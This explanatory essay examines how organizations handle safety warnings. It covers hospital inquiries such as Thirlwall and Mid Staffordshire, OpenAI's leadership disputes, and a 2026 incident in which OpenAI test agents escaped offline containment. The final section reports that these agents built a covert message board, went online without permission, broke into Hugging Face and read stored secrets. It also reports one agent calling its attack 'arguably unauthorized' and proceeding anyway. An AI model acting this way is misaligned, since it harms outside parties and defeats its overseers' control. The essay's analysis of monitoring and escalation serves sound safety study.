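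In 2006, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson published *Making It Safe*, a study based on a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units that were taking part in projects to improve care. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists, who look after patients' breathing. Rank made less difference to how safe staff felt where the doctors in charge invited other people's contributions and showed that they valued them. Staff in these units also felt safer overall, and units where staff felt safer were more engaged in improving care.

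The answers came from one survey, as in much of this research, so it is hard to say what caused what. Units that had signed up to improve may also have been unusually open to criticism. The questions about leaders covered whether they welcomed input, not whether they acted on it, so an avoidant leader could score very well.

### The doctors at the Countess of Chester

Reports from senior staff can also go unanswered. At the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England, the people raising the alarm were consultants, the most senior doctors in a British hospital.

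In June 2015 three babies died within about two weeks on the hospital's neonatal unit, and the consultant in charge noticed that the same nurse, Lucy Letby, had been on duty each time. Courts later convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby* reports that she maintains her innocence and that judges twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024. Some medical experts have since disputed the prosecution's evidence.

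A public inquiry under Lady Justice Thirlwall, an appeal court judge, examined how the hospital handled the doctors' concerns and published its report on 15 September 2026. Thirlwall did not review the convictions. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), she was careful not to interfere with the work of the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which looks into possible miscarriages of justice.

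The concerns reached people with authority fairly early, but nobody acted on them for a long time. In February 2016 the lead consultant sent the medical director a review of the deaths and asked for a meeting. The meeting took place in May, and the nurse stayed on the unit. On 24 June, after two triplets had died on consecutive days, the consultant phoned a senior manager and asked her to keep the nurse off the next day's shift, but the manager refused. In July the hospital moved the nurse to an office job.

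Some of the doctors now wanted to involve the police. The executives asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, a professional body, to review the unit, and then commissioned further reviews of the babies' cases. Meanwhile the nurse filed a grievance about her treatment, and the hospital upheld it. In January 2017 the chief executive told the consultants to apologize to her and treat the matter as closed, and the hospital wanted two of them to enter mediation with her. The hospital did not contact the police until the spring of 2017, almost two years after the first deaths.

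The executives proposed mediation, which treated a disagreement about facts as a personal quarrel and couldn't establish why babies had died. The outside reviews also failed to address the doctors' question of whether someone had harmed the babies on purpose, because they examined the care on the unit. The inquiry found that the Royal College should have known from the start that this was a matter for the police.

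The Thirlwall inquiry found "a complete failure" to protect the babies despite repeated warnings (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*). Nobody seemed to have understood that a hospital has to act when it suspects a member of staff of deliberate harm, even if colleagues aren't sure. This criticism holds even if the convictions are wrong, because the doctors had a serious suspicion, the managers couldn't rule it out themselves, and an early police investigation could also have helped an innocent nurse. The inquiry also concluded that earlier action would have saved some of the babies, but that conclusion depends on the convictions being right.

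Conflict avoidance may explain only part of what happened. The three-month wait for a meeting and the series of reviews look like conflict avoidance, as does the attempt to end the dispute without answering the question that had caused it. But the executives were willing to confront the consultants, and on 24 June a manager openly turned down a doctor's request. The inquiry also identified another motive. *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) notes that the inquiry criticized the chief executive, the medical director and the nursing director for obstructing a police investigation and acting to protect the hospital's reputation. An executive with either motive would prefer another review to calling the police. Ham thinks the inquiry paid too little attention to the hospital's board, which was supposed to question the executives.

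### Suspicion is enough

Thirlwall made 17 recommendations. The most relevant one, in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45*, is a one-page protocol for managers who hear that a colleague may have deliberately harmed a patient. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, is to produce it by 31 March 2027. It would work like this:

- Managers must act immediately on any suspicion that someone raises in good faith.
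- It makes no difference whether the manager believes it, or whether the person raising it is sure.
- Managers may do nothing only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must put that judgment on record.

Before Challenger's last launch, the engineers lost the argument because they had to show that the shuttle was not ready to fly. The protocol reverses that burden of proof. It also makes a concern hard for an avoidant manager to evade. Thanking the doctor and promising to think about it would break the rule, and dismissing the concern would require a written judgment that a later investigator could read.

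Moving every nurse whom a colleague suspects will harm some who did nothing wrong, and recording the manager's reasons won't restore their reputations. Thirlwall accepts this risk because the alternative is to leave patients in danger while managers decide.

The inquiry also raised a problem with the "just culture" that English hospitals have promoted for years, which looks for faults in the system before blaming individuals. *Has the NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), by the law firm Bevan Brittan, describes Thirlwall's concern that this approach may have made the health service reluctant to hold individuals accountable. If Edmondson is right, blaming people less should encourage them to report mistakes. But it can also give managers who hate confrontation a respectable reason to avoid difficult conversations.

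The government has promised a full response, but accepting the inquiry's recommendations may not be enough. The Department of Health and Social Care (2025) told the inquiry that governments had accepted the recommendations of many earlier inquiries without getting the change they expected.

### Mid Staffordshire and the guardians

One of those earlier inquiries concerned Stafford Hospital, where patients suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009. Robert Francis, the barrister who led it, reported in 2013 that the board of the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, had put finances and national targets ahead of care and had not listened enough to patients and staff. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, had filed around 100 reports about poor care and short staffing and received hardly any response. Colleagues threatened her for speaking up, and many senior doctors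 avoided getting involved. Because fear, futility and financial pressure were all present at Stafford, it would be hard to single out conflict avoidance as the cause.

In 2015 Francis published a second review, *Freedom to Speak Up*, which led to a new job in English hospitals, the Freedom to Speak Up guardian. Guardians are members of staff whom colleagues can approach in confidence with any concern. They help the person take the concern to someone who can deal with it, check whether the person gets an answer, and report general patterns to the board. They don't normally investigate concerns themselves, and they can't order managers to act. They also work for the organization they may have to challenge.

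Staff do use the guardians, who recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017–18 and more than 32,000 in 2023–24. The increase could mean that staff trust guardians more, that hospitals have more problems, or that more organizations have guardians. As with error counts, the total alone isn't enough to tell which. Fewer than one in five of the recent cases involved patient safety or quality of care. Bullying and other bad behavior at work came up more often.

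The yearly survey of health service staff in England is a better guide to whether anything happens after staff speak up. In 2024, about 62% said they felt safe speaking up about any concern, but only about half were confident that their organization would address it. Both figures had hardly changed since 2021, while the number of cases brought to guardians rose by more than half. Guardians may have prevented a decline, and they have helped many individuals. But the survey shows no sign that greater use of guardians made staff in general less likely to see speaking up as futile.

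In July 2025 the government announced that it would close the National Guardian's Office, which trains and supports the guardians, and move its work elsewhere in the health service. Hospitals were to keep their own guardians, so the change mainly affects who supports them and compares hospitals, and it gives guardians no power to demand a decision.

### Receiving a concern and deciding on it

A hospital can have a form, a guardian and a policy on speaking up without requiring anyone to answer the questions staff raise.

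| Channel | What the employee gets | Who must decide | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident form | A record, and perhaps a review | Whoever handles the report, if they choose to investigate | Work continues |
| Guardian | A confidential hearing and help with raising the concern | A manager, whom the guardian can only press | The guardian can go to senior leaders or the board |
| Thirlwall's proposed protocol | Immediate action on a good-faith suspicion | The manager who hears it | The manager has broken the rule |

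An incident form mostly helps people who don't know whom to tell, and a guardian helps people who are afraid to tell a manager directly. Neither helps much when a leader already knows of the problem and would rather not settle it. In that case, a company needs a named person who must decide by a deadline, and a rule about what happens to the work until then. The employee who raised the concern should also be told the decision and the reasons for it.

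Requiring a senior decision on every report would be unworkable. Of 400 reports in a month, perhaps 390 need only a quick look from someone competent. The requirement therefore has to apply only above a certain grade, and managers who want to avoid an argument will be tempted to grade a report just below it. One remedy is to let the person who filed the report challenge the grade with someone outside the manager's department.

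### What carries over to AI companies

The inspector general's method is the easiest thing for an AI company to copy. The company could draw 200 model tests at random, have people from another team read the logs, and count the times a model did something it wasn't supposed to. If they find 20 events and staff reported 3 of them, the company knows that its incident forms capture about 15% of such events. The method requires complete logs and reviewers who can recognize misbehavior, but nobody has to admit to having stayed silent.

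Counting reports is less useful, because hospitals have many similar events to count and AI companies often don't. Thousands of patients receive the same drugs on the same wards every month. Suppose that a hospital normally gets 40 reports of a certain kind in a quarter and an AI company gets 2 reports of serious model misbehavior. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the hospital's count will fall to half or less by chance less than once in a thousand quarters. The AI company's count will do so in about 41% of quarters. A sudden drop should worry the hospital, but it tells the company almost nothing. (Minor alerts from automated monitoring may be common enough to count properly.)

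Staff at AI companies may also find it harder than hospital staff do to tell what they should report. Hospitals have long had lists of harmful events, yet staff didn't recognize most of the harm in the 2012 sample as reportable. An engineer who sees a model do something new has no list to check. The engineer whose supposedly offline model fetched a web page might reasonably take it for a network fault. Written examples would help, and so would an instruction to report anything the test plan didn't allow for, however harmless it looks.

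Thirlwall's rule that suspicion is enough may suit an AI company better than a hospital. Moving a nurse on suspicion can ruin an innocent person's career, whereas pausing a test on suspicion wastes computing time and delays a schedule. Under a similar OpenAI rule from August 2026, a team should pause if it can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is a harder case, because a false alarm would harm those who depend on it.

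## Private assurances and postponed decisions: the evidence from OpenAI's leadership

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that he was "not proud of being conflict-averse" and that this had caused great pain for him and the company. In the same passage, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he regretted handling a conflict with OpenAI's previous board badly. That board had dismissed him in November 2023 and agreed within five days to reinstate him.

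Altman's post gives no example of a safety concern that went unsettled because he disliked arguments. He wrote it just after *The New Yorker* had published a critical profile of him and someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house, with a trial approaching in which former colleagues would question his honesty. He had been accused of telling two people opposite things, and "conflict-averse" is a kinder explanation for that than "dishonest". He also does not avoid every conflict, since in the same post he said he was proud of having refused Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sole control of the organization.

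### The witnesses and their interests

Much of the evidence comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, held in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. He wanted both men removed and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, tens of billions of dollars in damages. Musk also owns a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to undermine a rival. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports, but the jury was not asked to decide whether Altman avoids arguments.

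Almost everyone who has described Altman's leadership from the inside has something at stake:

| Person | Position at OpenAI | Interest today |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led safety work, left in 2020 | Runs Anthropic, a competitor |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, briefly chief executive in November 2023 | Runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist and director | Founded another AI company |
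| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Directors who voted to dismiss Altman | Have to justify a decision that failed |
| Joshua Achiam | Safety researcher | Still works for OpenAI, as "chief futurist" |

The books and articles on the subject add less independent evidence than their number suggests, because Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and the *New Yorker* investigation all cover the same crisis and draw heavily on the same few people. They also include some judgments of character that don't describe a decision. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, cites Hao's reporting that Murati told staff she wasn't "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), and that Amodei and his sister Daniela described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting". These remarks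 show how strongly senior people felt, but not which safety question Altman failed to settle.

### Microsoft's veto

The earliest episode concerns OpenAI's charter, which promised that if another organization came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Protecting this clause was Amodei's most important safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger under the clause, according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation.

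The investigation drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. He wrote them before he had a competing company to promote, so they are better evidence than an interview given years later. But they record only one side of a dispute, and Amodei concluded that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to accept the veto. It needed money to train larger models, and an investor was unlikely to want it to hand its resources to a rival. Altman could have decided that the money justified accepting the veto, told Amodei before signing, and argued it out with him. Amodei would have lost, but he would have known what Altman had decided and could have taken his objection to the board.

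Instead he learned of the veto at the last moment, much as the safety team in the earlier example learns from the release calendar that a test will continue. The reported facts are consistent with a leader who promises safety staff one thing and an investor another because he dreads disappointing either. They are equally consistent with deliberate concealment, or with a clause that the lawyers negotiated and nobody thought to mention.

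### Skipping the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. Witnesses and lawyers in the Musk case brought up two occasions when the board was allegedly bypassed.

In one account, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 before the review. Business Insider mentions this only as a complaint that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, included in a question to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that it is "a big problem" if a chief executive withholds such information from the board. He had no first-hand knowledge of what happened. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he was giving opinions on facts that Molo still had to prove, that he was paid $1,500 an hour, and that he estimated his earnings from the case at $300,000 to $375,000.

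If Microsoft did run the test early, the breach was Microsoft's, most likely because it was impatient to try out a product. Conflict avoidance would be a factor only if Altman knew and either chose not to confront OpenAI's largest investor or kept the matter from his board to avoid a difficult meeting.

The other occasion involves Altman more directly. Dupré reports in *Under Oath* that Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (DSB). This appears to be the same episode that Sutskever described in a 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and the model was GPT-4 Turbo.

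OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about that section in October 2025. Sutskever's answers, in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, weaken the memo considerably. All the screenshots in the section came from Murati, and Sutskever had not asked Kwon what he told Altman. Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had been for or against a review, though at the time he thought he knew. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

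This complaint reached the directors through Murati and then Sutskever. Warnings at NASA became weaker as managers passed them on, but this one may have become stronger, since a possible misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon was presented to the directors under the heading "Lying". Murati's testimony is better evidence than the relayed complaint, because she heard Altman's statement herself and repeated the accusation under oath.

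If she is right, Altman gave her false information about a safety process, which is deception if he knew it was false. Attributing the decision to the legal team would also have been an effective way to avoid an argument. She could have objected if he had said that he wanted to skip the review, but the legal team wasn't there for her to disagree with. Avoiding conflict is one possible motive, and saving the time a review takes is another.

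Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### Murati on "big controversial things"

The best evidence of a general habit also comes from Murati. She testified that Altman had trouble "making decisions on big controversial things" and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which reprints a *Business Insider* report. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying he told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person".

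That closely resembles the hypothetical chief executive who privately agrees with the head of safety and then with the head of research. Murati reported directly to Altman and saw this herself. She now runs a competing company, but she backed his return in 2023 because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. Someone who only wanted to damage him would have had little reason to do that.

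But Murati also testified that safety was not her complaint about Altman. What bothered her was the "chaos" he created.

Her two statements are compatible, because a leader who can't settle large disputes will also have trouble with safety disputes that are large and controversial. If she remembers it correctly, the legal team's supposed clearance for GPT-4 Turbo affected a safety review, regardless of what she thought the main problem was. Still, the witness who describes the habit most clearly doesn't claim that it made OpenAI's models more dangerous.

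In his 52-page memo, Sutskever interpreted similar behavior more harshly. He opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. From the outside, it can be hard to tell whether a leader is deliberately setting people against each other or avoiding conflict. A leader who privately agrees with both sides also sets them against each other, and each side may conclude that the leader wanted the fight. Sutskever's screenshots could at best show what Altman said, so they could not establish whether he wanted his executives to fight.

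People with different interests support the claim that Altman avoids conflict. He admits to the trait himself, and Murati, who supported his return, describes how it worked. But there is no comparable evidence that he repeatedly failed to make decisions about safety. No witness has described a meeting at which OpenAI's safety staff asked Altman to stop something and he thanked them, put off the decision and let it continue. In several of the known episodes, someone did make a decision, and other people learned of it late or were given a false explanation.

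### How the directors found out

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to oversee Altman and could dismiss him, but it depended on him for much of what it knew. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him, according to The Mendocino Voice. She also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. If she is right, managers below him would also have been giving their teams and each other unreliable answers.

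Toner first learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director then and has children with Musk, testified that the whole board objected to the lack of communication. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become so popular, so Altman may not have thought it worth the board's time. If he stayed silent to escape objections he expected, that would be conflict avoidance, but the testimony doesn't show that he did.

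By the autumn of 2023, complaints about Altman had accumulated. Toner testified that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The pattern concerned his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. On 17 November, the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

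### The board avoided the argument too

The directors did not put their complaints to Altman before dismissing him. Sutskever had thought about his own concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government. When the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, asked him for evidence, he sent them the memo in a self-deleting e-mail. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

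Sutskever wasn't frank with everyone either. In October 2023 Toner published an article that he remembered as criticizing OpenAI and praising Anthropic. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point expressed support for the idea. This was around the time he was helping Toner build a case against Altman. When a leader gives different assurances to different colleagues, the people who work under that leader may end up doing the same.

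The directors' secrecy may have been tactical rather than a sign that they disliked conflict. Firing a chief executive without warning is one of the most confrontational things a board can do. Surprise was a rational tactic if they believed that Altman would talk his way out of any open discussion, or turn staff and investors against them before they could vote. But it had the same effect as avoidance, because nobody put the accusations to the people who could have answered them.

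The directors could have brought Altman, Murati and Kwon together to discuss the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, in a meeting that might have lasted an hour. They could have asked whether the legal team had said the model could skip the review, who told Murati that the team had said so, and whether the review took place. If Altman had misled Murati, the directors would have had a specific and provable reason to act. If he had misunderstood Kwon, they could have dropped the accusation and written a clearer rule about who may waive a review.

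Instead they had a memo full of second-hand claims. Sutskever also passed on Murati's account of what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her about Altman's departure from an earlier job at the investment firm Y Combinator. He hadn't asked Lightcap about it, or asked Brockman about a separate claim that Brockman's previous employer had fired him. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He called the whole process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

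The board never publicly gave a detailed reason for the dismissal. Employees revolted, and executives told the directors that the company would collapse without Altman. Sutskever signed a letter asking for Altman's return and testified that he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. The directors agreed to reinstate Altman and resign, so the company lost some of the people best placed to hold him to account. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court that the new directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

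### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. The company promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported that the team received only about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

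The size of the shortfall depends on how one reads the promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. A safety researcher might have expected 20 units every year from the start. A product manager could have read the promise as 20 units in total by 2027, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the reported 1 to 2% refers to the same 100 units, the team received 5 to 10% of what the researcher expected and 20 to 40% of what the product manager expected.

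| Reading of the promise | Units per year | Share the team received |
|---|---|---|
| 20% available throughout | 20 | 5–10% |
| 20% in total, spread over four years | 5 | 20–40% |

The team got far less than it was promised under either reading. But the promise had no yearly schedule, so nobody could point to a date on which OpenAI had broken it. Such a promise is convenient for a leader who wants to satisfy the safety team without taking hardware away from anyone else yet. Optimistic people also make such promises in good faith when they don't know how much hardware they will need.

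The simplest explanation for the shortfall is a commercial choice, since hardware that a safety team uses isn't available for products or for training the next model. Leike, who left for Anthropic in 2024, complained about priorities when he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". OpenAI's leaders overruled the team if they refused its requests for more hardware, but they avoided the conflict if they kept reassuring the team and never refused. The percentage alone can't show which happened, so one would need to see the requests and the replies to them.

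### The case for Altman

Altman denied under oath that he was dishonest, and the company's current leadership supports him. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members", according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. Taylor joined the board after the 2023 crisis, so he can speak only to Altman's behavior since then. Altman may well have changed after that experience, or become more careful with directors who could dismiss him again.

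WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, conducted the most thorough examination of the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also criticized the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, which fits Sutskever's later testimony that the process was rushed.

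If WilmerHale is right that the board did not fire Altman over safety, the 2023 crisis is poor evidence that conflict avoidance kept safety concerns from being settled. Murati's statement that her issue was not safety supports that reading. But a board that can't trust what its chief executive tells it can't oversee safety either, even if no particular model alarmed it. Outsiders also can't check the review. Tech Brew notes that it produced no written report, so the public has only a summary from OpenAI, which has a strong interest in putting the affair behind it.

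Joshua Achiam defended Altman's record on safety in 2023. As a safety researcher who had been at OpenAI since 2017, he was in a better position to judge than most of Altman's defenders. His view shows that OpenAI's safety staff did not all agree that their concerns were going unheard. He still works there, and his job includes the safe deployment of advanced AI, according to ABC7 News. But people who stay at a company are more likely to think well of its leader than people who leave.

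Altman may also disagree with many safety researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that he told *The New Yorker* his outlook doesn't fit well with much of traditional AI safety. A leader who thinks a concern is exaggerated has no reason to give it a fifth of the company's hardware, whether or not he avoids conflict. OpenAI's executives have also rejected safety concerns openly. When two employees warned in 2026 that the company wasn't monitoring its tests properly, executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

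Disagreement alone doesn't explain the assurances. If Altman never thought that the merger clause or the Superalignment team deserved so much, he could have said so in 2019 and 2023. Safety staff would have been angry, and some might have left earlier, but they would have known that they had to persuade him or go to the board. Instead, some of them spent months or years relying on commitments that were worth much less than they thought.

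### Leaders at other companies

Much less is public about how leaders at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI handle internal disagreement over safety. Outsiders know so much about OpenAI because its board fired its chief executive and one of its founders then sued, which allowed lawyers to demand private messages and question executives under oath. The lack of similar records from the other companies doesn't mean they handle disagreement better, because a company where everyone successfully avoided the argument wouldn't have left any.

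At the trial, an OpenAI employee testified that Musk, who now runs xAI, had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU. Humiliating a critic fits a leader who punishes bad news better than one who avoids conflict. But a single insult from Musk's time with OpenAI is weak evidence about how xAI works today, and the account comes from an employee of the company Musk was suing.

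Amodei's notes have a similar limit. They describe his experience of losing an argument about safety at OpenAI that never fully took place, but they can't show how he treats people at Anthropic who object to his decisions.

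## Warnings misjudged or overruled under release pressure: OpenAI's Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet, although the test was supposed to keep them offline, and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The breach did damage outside OpenAI, whereas nobody has shown that the quarrels among its leaders in 2023 did. Employees had noticed parts of the problem several times in the eight weeks before OpenAI stopped the test.

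### What employees saw, and when

The trouble began in May, during training runs in which agents were supposed to work separately. They found they could leave each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software. In one of the earliest notes, an agent asked the others for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board, where agents also shared ways of getting online. The breach itself resulted from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do without them.

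OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence for 2026:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | OpenAI has not said whether the team told anyone |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
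| 5–6 July | After the server failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning | Tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

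Two groups of employees had therefore seen the message board by 5 July, but according to the technical report, its existence and meaning "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

OpenAI published two accounts of the breach on 26 August. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have" and adds that weak escalation contributed to the breach. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the signals when it published these accounts.

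### Hacking during a hacking test

On 27 June, responders investigated an alert about agents probing OpenAI's internal network. They identified the test the agents belonged to and found that the agents were using the software server both as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. On-call staff then advised letting the test continue.

Part of the explanation may be that they failed to recognize a new kind of event. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack, so anyone who traces an attack to ExploitGym has a reason not to worry about it. OpenAI writes that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. Brockman has also said that OpenAI underestimated its models' hacking skills, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. But an executive would naturally prefer that explanation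 to saying the company had been warned.

But the agents were supposed to attack practice targets, and the responders had found them at work on OpenAI's own network. The responders could see that this was outside the test without understanding the message board.

Someone who is almost sure that an alert is harmless may still have good reason to stop a test. A simple rule is:

**pause if r × H > D**

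Here r is the chance that the activity leads to serious harm, H is the size of that harm and D is the harm done by the delay. Suppose D is 1 for a day's pause and H is 200 for a break-in at another company (both numbers are invented). Pausing is then worthwhile if r is above 0.5%. A responder who is 98% sure that nothing is wrong should still pause, because the remaining 2% is four times the threshold.

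Now suppose a release depends on the test and the responder expects blame for any delay, so pausing feels like a loss of 10. The threshold rises to 5%, and the same responder lets the test run. Release pressure can have this effect even if nobody gives an order or misreads the evidence. None of the on-call staff has publicly described the decision made on 27 June, so it is unknown whether release pressure had this effect then.

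Unclear decision rights probably mattered too. On-call staff "advised", which suggests that somebody else could have decided, but OpenAI hasn't said who received the advice or whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves. They concluded that stopping was "not required", so they seem to have assumed that a test should continue unless something forces people to end it. Nothing suggests that the question of stopping reached a leader who then avoided it.

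### Repairing the server

The agents' activity overloaded the software server late on 4 July. The next day responders found signs of the intrusion, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they blocked the weakness the agents had used, and OpenAI reported it to the company that makes the software. The people in charge could evidently act quickly on a problem they understood.

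They understood it as a security problem, but no one had explained why agents that were supposed to work alone had been cooperating. Argyris would have called the repair single-loop learning, because it did not change the habits behind the error. As a side effect, the rebuild cleared the message board from the server. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the agents took about a day to get back online and start a new board.

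The May sighting might have changed this if it had reached the people handling the repair. The team that made the sighting may have kept quiet, told a manager who dropped it, or filed a report that nobody connected with the server failure. Novelty is a reasonable excuse for not understanding what the message board meant, but a weaker one for the internet access, because OpenAI had already decided which agents should stay offline and the team could see that some were online.

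Vaughan's normalization of deviance may fit better. Models often cheat in training by finding shortcuts their developers didn't intend, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has observed. An agent that sneaks online to look up an answer could seem like just another trick to people who routinely deal with them.

The information also had to pass between departments. Security staff looked after the server, while alignment researchers were responsible for judging the agents' behavior. Someone needed to compare the May sighting with the June alert. OpenAI plans a new escalation protocol that will specify which teams must respond, which implies that no one had been clearly responsible for making that comparison.

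Release pressure could explain why the tests resumed only a day after the repairs, but they could have resumed that quickly without it. If those in charge thought the only problem was a hacked server, which they had fixed, they would have seen no point in waiting longer.

The agents had done most of the damage at Hugging Face by 16 July, when the company announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a possible victim, which would be odd if its staff suspected their own agents. It looks as though they had not recognized what had happened, and so had no disagreement to avoid. The alert on 19 July led staff to the tests, and on 20 July they connected them to the Hugging Face break-in. Between that alert and the first stops, agents read 956 of the passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI kept in its cloud systems.

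### The e-mails that got an answer

Months before the breach, two employees e-mailed top executives to warn them about poor monitoring, and heard back that tests had to keep to the release schedule. *The New York Times* reported the exchange on 29 September 2026. According to the copy of the article in Business Standard, the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

The executives replied to the employees' warning and gave the schedule as their reason, which is the most direct evidence of release pressure in the affair. The article says that the executives ignored the employees, but this looks more like overruling than avoidance. The warning had reached the executives in writing, so no manager in between could have softened it.

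Even so, the executives may have avoided part of the question. Their answer that tests can't wait explains the hurry, but not whether the monitoring was good enough or who would be responsible if it wasn't. In a full refusal, they might have said that the monitoring was weak and that the company accepted the risk until the release, and named the executive who made that decision. The employees could then have brought the decision to the board's safety committee. The complete e-mails would show how close the executives came to saying this.

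The two employees seem to have identified the right weakness. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but they weren't running on the tests that led to the breach. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the breach using what it had learned about this behavior.

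Better monitoring might also have produced one more alert for someone to dismiss. Responders had looked at the agents' activity two weeks before the break-in and let it continue. Monitoring would at least have shown them the agents' reasoning, some of which was hard to misread. One agent, reasoning about attacking Hugging Face, noted that "This is arguably unauthorized", then went on to consider its goal.

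Employees told the *Times* that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most everyday security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. If that is right, Altman's dislike of conflict explains little about how OpenAI handled these warnings. A chief executive might delegate security to avoid arguments about it, but most delegate it whether or not they dislike conflict.

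OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for them and acts at once when outside researchers report a flaw. He acknowledged that it needs to improve faster. But the researchers told the *Times* that they had found ways to read employees' internal messages and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

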